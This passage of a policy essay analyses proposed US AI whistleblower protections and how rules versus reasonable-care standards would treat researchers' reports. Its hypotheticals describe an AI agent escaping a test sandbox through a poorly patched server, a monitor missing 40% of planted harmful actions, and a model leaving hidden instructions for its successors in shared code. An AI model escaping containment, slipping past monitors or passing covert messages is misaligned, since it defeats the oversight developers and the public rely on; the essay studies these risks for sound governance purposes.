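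Congress could protect both employees by joining the two grounds with "or". The bill would then cover information about a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose, or about a failure to respond appropriately to one. The evaluator who finds the danger on Monday could rely on the first ground, and a colleague who complains in June that nobody has acted could rely on the second.

### Adding state law

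AIWI and CARMA would also extend the federal-law ground to violations of state AI laws. As the bill stands, an employee who reports that her company is violating SB 53 is not reporting a violation of federal law. Gitau and colleagues point out that the statute for federal employees protects reports about "any law" without distinguishing federal from state law. Sarbanes-Oxley, by contrast, names only federal laws.

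Employees in California would gain less from this amendment than others, because section 1102.5 already protects reports of a breach of SB 53. It would do more for contractors, whom California law generally excludes, and for employees in states with weaker whistleblower laws who work for a covered developer. A federal claim would also offer double back pay.

How much the amendment added would depend on which state laws remained in force. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal duties, according to the office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two main sponsors. The federal-law ground would then cover duties that now exist only in state law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has since been working on a version that would override only state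 laws less strict than the federal one.

The bill doesn't explicitly protect employees who refuse orders. A further amendment would protect them if they reasonably believe that obeying would break a federal law or a state law on AI. They would not need the kind of proof that Bailey, the chicken hauler, needed about the weight of his trailer. The amendment would not protect someone who refused to approve a dangerous but lawful release.

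### A containment weakness with a bad patch

Suppose Ines tests AI agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep them off the open internet. In March an agent gets out through the server the sandbox uses to download software. The company blocks the outside address the agent reached. In April Ines shows that an agent can reach other addresses through the same server. She tells her manager that the fix is inadequate, and the company fires her.

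The federal-law ground probably doesn't help Ines. In October 2026 three federal bodies published ten practices for managing incidents while training or testing advanced agents. They urged developers to limit agents' network access and to keep monitoring systems out of the agents' reach, but as Lau and colleagues note, the practices are voluntary. The federal law against breaking into computers is aimed mainly at intentional intrusion, and Ines is complaining about carelessness. AIWI and CARMA's state-law amendment would give her a legal basis if her employer's SB 53 framework promised to isolate agents during tests.

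To rely on the response ground, she first has to defend her belief in the danger. The weakness is specific, because she can name the server. Whether the danger is substantial depends on what the agent could do if it escaped. If it can barely write working code, an escape would be only a nuisance. If it is as capable as the agents that broke into Hugging Face, her case is much stronger, although the company could argue that an intrusion into one firm's servers threatens that firm rather than the public.

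Ines then has to defend her view of the patch. The company can produce the patch and perhaps twenty later test runs in which no agent escaped. Those runs are weak evidence, because an agent that escapes in one run out of twenty on average would still have about a 36% chance of not escaping in any of them. Ines's demonstration is about the best evidence anyone could have that the repair didn't work. She can also cite the federal practices, since a response can be inappropriate without breaking a binding rule, and blocking one address hardly limits an agent's network access. The company's best answer is that it also monitors the agents closely and that a response can be appropriate without being perfect. If Ines had merely thought the patch looked flimsy, she would be in nearly the same position as Calhoun, the driver who wanted longer truck inspections.

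Ines's security ground could be her strongest or could fail completely, depending on where the model's weights are stored. She is complaining that an AI system can get out, while the bill's definition concerns a person getting hold of one. If the machines in the sandbox store the weights, the two overlap, because an agent or an intruder could send a copy through the faulty server. She would then not need a danger to the public or a bad response, and the patch would matter only if it had closed the hole. But if the sandbox only exchanges text with a model that runs elsewhere, an agent can escape without giving anyone the weights. She should therefore say in her email whether the weights are within reach.

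The model must also be comparable to the state of the art at the time of the lapse. Ines could easily show this for her company's newest model, but she might not be able to for a two-year-old one, even if a thief could do a lot of harm with it.

Her position would be worse if she worked for an independent organization that tests the developer's models but is not its paid contractor. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower for work, so Gitau and colleagues conclude that she would have no protection against the developer. They want the bill to cover anyone to whom a developer gives access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

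### The bill in Congress

The Senate referred S. 1792 to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions on May 15, 2025. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, reported that 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman in support. As of June 2026, the committee had taken no recorded action on the bill, according to Legisletter's bill tracker, *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation.

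In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent before senators left to campaign, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The attempt failed. Any single senator can block a bill under that procedure, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* explains. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Grassley's bill may have been one of them. Wider talks on a bipartisan Senate bill about AI safety had also stalled, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

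The bill was still pending on November 5. At the start of December, Congress was still negotiating the defense bill, so Grassley and Coons's amendment might still pass as part of it that year. Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections, and the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). If S. 1792 hasn't passed by then, it lapses, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

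## Which mix of rules and standards would best support reports by AI researchers

If S. 1792 lapses in January, its sponsors can redraft it, and states will keep writing their own laws. A legislature could write developers' safety duties as specific rules or as a general duty of reasonable care. It could also require developers to follow frameworks they write themselves, or combine all three approaches. These options are easier to compare when applied to particular complaints.

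### Six reports under four designs

Suppose six employees of one developer each complain to a manager, and the company dismisses all of them.

An incident manager has learned that somebody copied a model's weights three weeks ago and that the company hasn't told the state. A member of the cybersecurity team complains that the company skipped an evaluation it had publicly promised to run. The researcher with the ten-attempt test is also among the six. A monitoring engineer disputes the company's argument that staff can use a new model because a second model watches it and will catch any sabotage. Her team planted 50 harmful actions as a check, and the monitor missed 20. A security engineer reports that 400 people can copy the weights, although only about 30 need to. Finally, someone on the training team notices that a model has begun leaving instructions for its successors in the company's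 shared code, which no rule mentions because nobody expected it.

A statute with only specific rules sets deadlines and numerical limits. A statute with only a general standard requires developers to take reasonable care to assess and reduce severe risks, so a careless developer is in breach even if nobody has been harmed. Under developer-written frameworks, each company must publish and follow its own framework. SB 53 adds several fixed duties to this requirement, so it is already a mixture. The layered mix combines fixed duties to report incidents and keep records, a general duty of care, and guidance from a government agency on what that duty requires.

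In the table, "firm" means that the company can dispute little except the facts, and "disputed" means that competent experts could testify for either side. No court has applied any of these designs to an AI company, so the entries are estimates.

| Report | Specific rules only | Reasonable care only | Developer-written frameworks | Layered mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed incident deadline | Firm | Weak, since a duty to reduce risks may not include telling the state | Firm if the framework sets a deadline | Firm |
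| Promised evaluation skipped | None, unless a rule requires that evaluation | Disputed | Firm | Disputed, but the records show that nobody ran it |
| Evaluation run too weakly | Firm if a rule sets the number of attempts, otherwise none | Disputed | Firm if the framework sets the number | Fairly firm if the guidance gives a number |
| Safety argument resting on unreliable monitoring | None, unless a rule sets a maximum miss rate | Disputed | None, unless the framework says how reliable a monitor must be | Disputed, with the miss rate on record |
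| Lax access to model weights | Firm if a rule limits access | Fairly firm where security engineers agree on the basics | Depends on the wording | Fairly firm |
| Hazard no rule foresaw | None | Disputed | None, unless the framework has a broad promise | Disputed |

The monitoring engineer's complaint shows how a general duty can lead to a dispute even when everyone accepts the numbers. The monitor misses 40% of harmful actions. If a model tried five of them and the misses were independent, at least one would get through about 92% of the time. The company will answer that the monitor would also catch at least one of the five about 99% of the time, and that staff need only one alarm to shut the model down. Both calculations are right, and which matters more depends on whether a single missed action, such as sending out a copy of the weights, could do serious damage.

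The employee who reports the skipped evaluation does better under a framework law than under the layered mix, because she needs no expert to show a breach. A legislature that adopts the layered mix should therefore keep SB 53's duty to comply with the framework. The two duties would also work well together, because a developer that promised very little in its framework to avoid liability would still have to test its models carefully.

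The mix also does little for the employee who found the messages in the code. Guidance can't describe a problem that its writers didn't foresee, so she would have to argue about whether the behavior matters. Danger-based protection would help only if she could say what harm might follow, and early on she may not know. SB 53 protects reports only of the kinds of catastrophe on its list. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators, recommend protecting reports of any severe danger, however it arises, which would remove one obstacle for her.

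### An illustrative calculation

A law that contains both rules and a standard gives some employees two routes to protection and others at least one. A rough calculation can illustrate how much this might help, but its percentages are hypothetical because nobody has measured them.

Suppose researchers might report 100 hazards. Specific rules cover 30 of them and protect 90% of the reports about those 30, or 27% of all reports. A reasonable care standard covers 90 hazards, including all 30 under the rules, but protects only 25% of the reports it covers, or 22.5% of all reports. With these numbers, rules alone protect slightly more reports than the standard alone. The standard would do better if it protected more than 30% of the reports it covered.

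Now suppose that employees can use both the rule and the standard. For the 30 hazards covered by both, a report has a 10% chance of failing under the rule and a 75% chance of failing under the standard. If these outcomes are independent, the report fails under both, and so goes unprotected, 7.5% of the time. The other 60 hazards are covered only by the standard. The overall chance of protection is 0.3 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.75) + 0.6 × 0.25, or about 43%.

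| | Standard protects 25% of the reports it covers | Standard protects 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 27% | 27% |
| Standard alone | 22.5% | 45% |
| Both, if they succeed independently | 42.75% | 58.5% |
| Both, if the standard never saves a report that fails under a rule | 42% | 57% |

The outcomes under the rule and the standard probably wouldn't be independent. A judge who thinks an employee misread the test log may reject her belief under both. The bottom row shows the extreme case, in which the standard never protects a report that fails under the rule. The total barely falls, because only three reports in a hundred fail under a rule. Nearly all of the gain comes from the 60 hazards that the rules don't cover.

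A different correlation, between the hazards the rules cover and the reports the standard protects, could matter much more. Legislatures tend to write rules for practices that experts already agree on, and that agreement also makes it easier to defend a belief about reasonable care. Suppose the standard protects 50% of reports about the 30 hazards under the rules but only 12.5% of reports about the other 60. Its average is still 25%, but the share of reports protected by the rules and the standard together drops from about 43% to 36%, because the standard is weakest for the hazards that no rule covers.

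Adding rules can also weaken the standard. Joe, the exhausted truck driver, had to overcome a presumption that driving within the hours limit was safe. An AI developer would similarly argue that following every rule shows reasonable care. If that argument cut the standard's success on the 60 uncovered hazards from 25% to 10%, the total would be about 34%, which is still better than rules alone. A legislature could avoid much of the loss by stating that compliance with the specific rules doesn't settle whether a developer took reasonable care.

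Writing rules for ten more hazards that only the standard covers now would raise the combined law's total from about 43% to 49.5%. Making the standard succeed ten percentage points more often would raise it to about 49%. The two changes help almost equally on these assumptions, so the sensible choice depends on which is easier to achieve. A rule on the number of attempts in a bioweapons test may soon be feasible, but nobody would yet know how to write one for messages that a model leaves to its successors.

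The calculation counts every hazard equally, although one unforeseen hazard could be worse than a hundred late filings. It also assumes that employees report what they see, but many don't.

### Experiments and surveys on vague law and on reporting

Kaplow argued that a rule is cheaper to look up than a standard is to interpret. *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms* (1997) raises the possibility that, if so, people might pay for legal advice in advance under a rule but not under a standard. An employee who reasoned that way would have the least help with standards, which is where she would need it most.

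Experiments suggest that precision matters less on its own than this argument implies. *Social Norms, Self-Interest and Ambiguity of Legal Norms* (Feldman and Harel, 2008) compared how well people complied with rules and with standards. The two forms had similar effects when participants had no information about social norms, but different effects when they did. A norm of breaking the law had a much greater effect than a norm of obeying it. A second study found a similar relationship between self-interest and ambiguity.

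In *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023) ran experiments with 3,226 participants, who had money at stake. Ambiguity made people less likely to follow a rule and less likely to disapprove of others who bent it. The second finding bears more directly on whistleblowing, because if a vague testing duty makes colleagues more tolerant of a ten-attempt test, the researcher will have fewer allies when she objects. But both sets of experiments studied whether people obey a rule or condemn those who bend it, not whether an employee would risk a well-paid job to report her employer.

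Workplace surveys come closer to that question, although they can't isolate the effect of a law's wording. In *Does Type of Wrongdoing Affect the Whistle-Blowing Process?*, Near and colleagues (2004) surveyed employees of a large military base. Those who had seen mismanagement, sexual harassment or unspecified legal violations were significantly more likely to report it than those who had seen theft, waste, safety problems or discrimination.

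Employees reported mismanagement more readily than theft, even though theft is among the clearest offenses and mismanagement among the vaguest. This doesn't fit the idea that people mainly report clear violations. Safety problems ranked low, which is discouraging for AI. But the types of wrongdoing also differed in how much they cost, how good the evidence was and how widely the organization retaliated, so the comparison can't establish what caused the difference in reporting. All the data were self-reported by employees at one base. *Type of wrongdoing and whistle-blowing* (2011), a later study of management accountants and financial fraud, also found that the type of wrongdoing affected whether people reported it, but found no relationship between type and retaliation.

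The seriousness of the wrongdoing seems to be a more consistent influence. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches*, a systematic review of research on whistleblowing intentions, found 14 studies that examined severity, and in all 14, people were more willing to report more severe wrongdoing. However, stating an intention to report is easier than reporting, and an AI researcher often can't tell how severe a hazard is until somebody runs a better test.

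Near and colleagues also asked employees why they had stayed silent, and the main reason was that they thought nothing could be done. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) reports the same concern in much larger surveys of US federal employees, covering more than 13,000 people in 1992 and more than 40,000 in 2010. It concludes that whether the agency would act on a report mattered more to employees than fear of consequences for themselves. That fear had some basis, since in both years about a third of those who thought their agency had identified them as the source of a report also perceived threats or acts of reprisal.

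The 2010 survey also indicates that a law limited to specific violations would miss much of the wrongdoing that civil servants see. About 11% of respondents had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the previous year. Of these, 39% said the most serious case was waste from a badly managed program, and fewer than 5% said it was a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Civil servants who see wrongdoing mostly see things that involve somebody's judgment, and much the same is probably true of AI evaluators.

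None of these studies compares reporting under a rule with reporting under a standard. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by showing evaluators the same ten-attempt log, randomly varying the accompanying legal text, and asking whether they would report the test and to whom. So far, the evidence for precise duties comes mostly from what courts do after a report. The surveys, which bear on whether employees report at all, give at least as much reason to improve the agency that receives reports as to make duties more precise. Ganz and Koch recommend that such agencies have technical AI expertise and meet fixed deadlines. They cite the European Union's whistleblowing directive, which requires an acknowledgment within seven days and substantive feedback within three months.

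### Starting with principles and adding rules

The best-known argument for starting with open-ended duties is *From Principles to Rules*, by Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024). They recommend that policymakers first require developers to follow high-level principles, such as keeping their systems safe and secure, while writing specific rules where they already can. They also recommend that regulators and outside parties closely oversee compliance, and that governments urgently build up their own expertise. They think the law should probably add more rules over time. They examine nine safety practices separately, including evaluations, information-sharing and security controls, because the right level of detail may differ between them.

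They also list seven assumptions behind the recommendation and accept that a more rule-heavy approach might be better for anyone who rejects them. The first two are that people understand the risks poorly and that many safety practices are still immature. Both remain largely true in 2026, but less uniformly. OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, so a detailed rule on that would have been premature. A rule requiring a stolen model to be reported within a fixed number of days would not be premature, and California already requires something close to it.

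Schuett and colleagues assume that developers are best placed to improve safety practices, but that their incentives differ from the public's. The first assumption still seems sound, because developers still have the models, the staff and the computing power. The second looks stronger than it did in 2024. Anthropic gave competition as a reason for dropping its pause pledge, and xAI adopted a limit on dishonesty, then released a model that exceeded it a week later.

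Two further assumptions are that regulators have limited expertise and information, and that they are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. SB 53 has given them a little more information by requiring large developers to submit summaries of risk from internal use to the state. It is less clear whether officials can judge those summaries, and Ganz and Koch were still asking for agencies with technical expertise in July 2026. An agency that can't tell whether ten attempts are enough will struggle both to write a rule about attempts and to assess a company that uses ten. It will do better at assessment only if it can see the logs and ask the company questions.

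The last assumption, that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty, is plausible for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but not for their employees. A company can ask a law firm what "reasonable care" requires, or discuss it privately with the regulator, while a researcher has to decide alone whether to report a concern. Principles would work much better for researchers if regulators published what they told developers.

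She would also need the close oversight that Schuett and colleagues recommend alongside the principles. SB 53 doesn't require independent audits. If California also relied mainly on broad principles, employees would face much of the uncertainty that the proposal places on well-funded developers.

### Making a general duty easier to invoke

Guidance is the simplest way to reduce that uncertainty. An agency could publish an annual note recommending, for example, that a biological-weapons evaluation normally give the model fifty attempts at each task and the tools customers will have. A developer could depart from the note if it recorded its reasons. The researcher could then quote the relevant passage from the note in her email. Her expertise would become an advantage, since an evaluator with her training would be expected to know the guidance. The company could still call the sixty evaluators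 who would defend ten attempts, but they would have to defend an unexplained departure from official advice.

Guidance can't remove all the guesswork from a calculation like Hand's formula, because the chance of an attack would remain uncertain, but it could specify how much testing a developer should do before relying on a low score. The statute should also state how much weight courts should give the guidance. Otherwise a judge might treat it as optional and rule against the researcher, while a company that follows all of it could claim that nobody may question a hazard the guidance doesn't cover.

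A technical standard can do the same job in more detail. Legislatures can adopt one by reference, as New Jersey's infection-control regulation did with the latest CDC publications, so that the legal duty changes when the standard does. But most people who know how to test frontier models work for the few companies that build them. *Rules and Standards when Compliance Costs are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) analyzes a regulator that doesn't know what precautions cost and learns by watching what companies do. Under an open-ended standard, companies act first and the regulator sets the requirement afterwards. Companies that are large relative to the market choose their early precautions to influence that requirement.

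Frontier AI fits that description fairly well. A developer that expects the agency to copy common practice has a reason to run ten attempts and say that fifty would be ruinous. Kotowski and colleagues conclude that this kind of posturing doesn't affect rules, because the regulator fixes them in advance. In practice, companies can also lobby over a proposed rule. An agency would do well to get its evidence about costs from people who don't build the models, such as outside evaluators and university laboratories.

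A presumption helps an employee by making the company disprove something she would otherwise have to prove. Ganz and Koch recommend one based on California's SB 497, under which the law would treat a dismissal or other punishment within 90 days of a protected disclosure as retaliation by default. The company dismissed the researcher a month after her email, so she would benefit. But this presumption only connects the dismissal to the email. She would still have to show that the email was a protected disclosure, which is the weakest part of her claim.

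She would gain more from a presumption about her belief. A statute could provide that an employee's belief in a breach is presumed reasonable if she reports a departure from agency guidance and the company has recorded no reason for it. The company then couldn't use a disagreement among experts to argue that she had no reasonable belief, though it could still show that she knew of a good reason that nobody had written down. The presumption wouldn't make every departure unlawful, and the ordinary test would still apply to reports of hazards outside the guidance.

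This mix of rules and standards depends on records. For each evaluation, a developer should have to record the model version, the number of attempts, the available tools, the results and who approved the test. It should also record how often its monitors miss planted problems and who can access the model's weights. A missing entry would breach a specific rule. An employee with a complaint about poor judgment could often report a clear breach as well, because people who run tests carelessly also tend to keep poor records.

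The company should have to keep these records for longer than employees have to bring a claim. Ganz and Koch want employees to have at least three years, so the six-month minimum for truckers' hours records would be far too short. A statute could also require courts to assume that a missing record would have supported the employee. Such a provision could have helped Bailey, the chicken hauler whose supervisor had seen the weight ticket.

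Records can support a report even if they aren't public. The researcher already has access to her own test logs, and confidential storage would keep dangerous details about pathogens or security secret. She would need a right to give the records to the agency without losing her protection or facing a trade secrets claim.

### Box-ticking, excessive reports and second-guessing

Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules can encourage a box-ticking attitude. A developer would show this attitude if it ran all fifty attempts on badly written tasks. Feldman and Smith (2013) write in *Behavioral Equity* that one traditional use of vague legal standards is to stop people from exploiting loopholes in specific rules. In a layered law, the general duty would still let the researcher report the bad tasks.

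Record-keeping can also become box-ticking. If a form only requires a tick to confirm that the team "considered" a risk, everyone will tick it, and the company will later produce the form as evidence of care. The agency should ask for facts that someone can check, such as the 20 planted actions that the monitor missed. It should also be willing to delete requirements that nobody uses, since filling in forms leaves engineers less time for testing.

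Evidence from other workplaces points against the further concern that a broad duty would produce too many reports. *A Word to the Wise*, by Miceli, Near and Dworkin, cites earlier research finding that most employees who think they have seen wrongdoing don't act on it, often because they believe nobody will fix the problem. Serious warnings also appear to be worth reading. According to NAVEX (2025), reports of an imminent threat to people, animals or property made up about 1.5% of reports at the median organization in 2024, and investigators substantiated 90% of them. However, NAVEX has a commercial interest because it sells hotline services, and it is much easier to confirm that a colleague made a threat than that an evaluation was too weak.

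The concern is more serious for evaluators, whose job is largely to report problems. Ganz and Koch rightly want the law to protect disclosures that employees make as part of their jobs. But that protection could go too far if combined with a 90-day presumption. An evaluator who sends her manager a critical test report every month is always within 90 days of her last disclosure, so the law would presume retaliation whenever the company dismissed her. A legislature could avoid this by starting the 90 days only when an employee says in writing that the company is handling a risk badly. Her routine reports would still be protected disclosures, but she would have to show that they contributed to her dismissal.

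Managers may object that courts will second-guess their decisions. Courts adopted the "not debatable" test partly for that reason, and the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board acknowledged the same tension when it urged Congress to keep looking for a balance between management control and employee protection. But a retaliation claim interferes with management less than the objection implies, because the judge doesn't decide whether ten attempts were enough. The company can release its model after ten attempts and still comply with whistleblower law, provided it doesn't punish the researcher for objecting.

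Staffing is a harder problem, because the researcher's managers may want to replace her if she refuses to defend the company's chosen method, as the Air Force did with White. Unlike his criticism, hers would be protected under the general duty, so moving her could be retaliation if it left her worse off. A legislature could let a company reassign such an employee to comparable safety work, with the same pay and seniority, after answering her complaint in writing. The company would get an evaluator willing to use its method, the researcher would keep her career, and the agency could read both her complaint and the company's answer.
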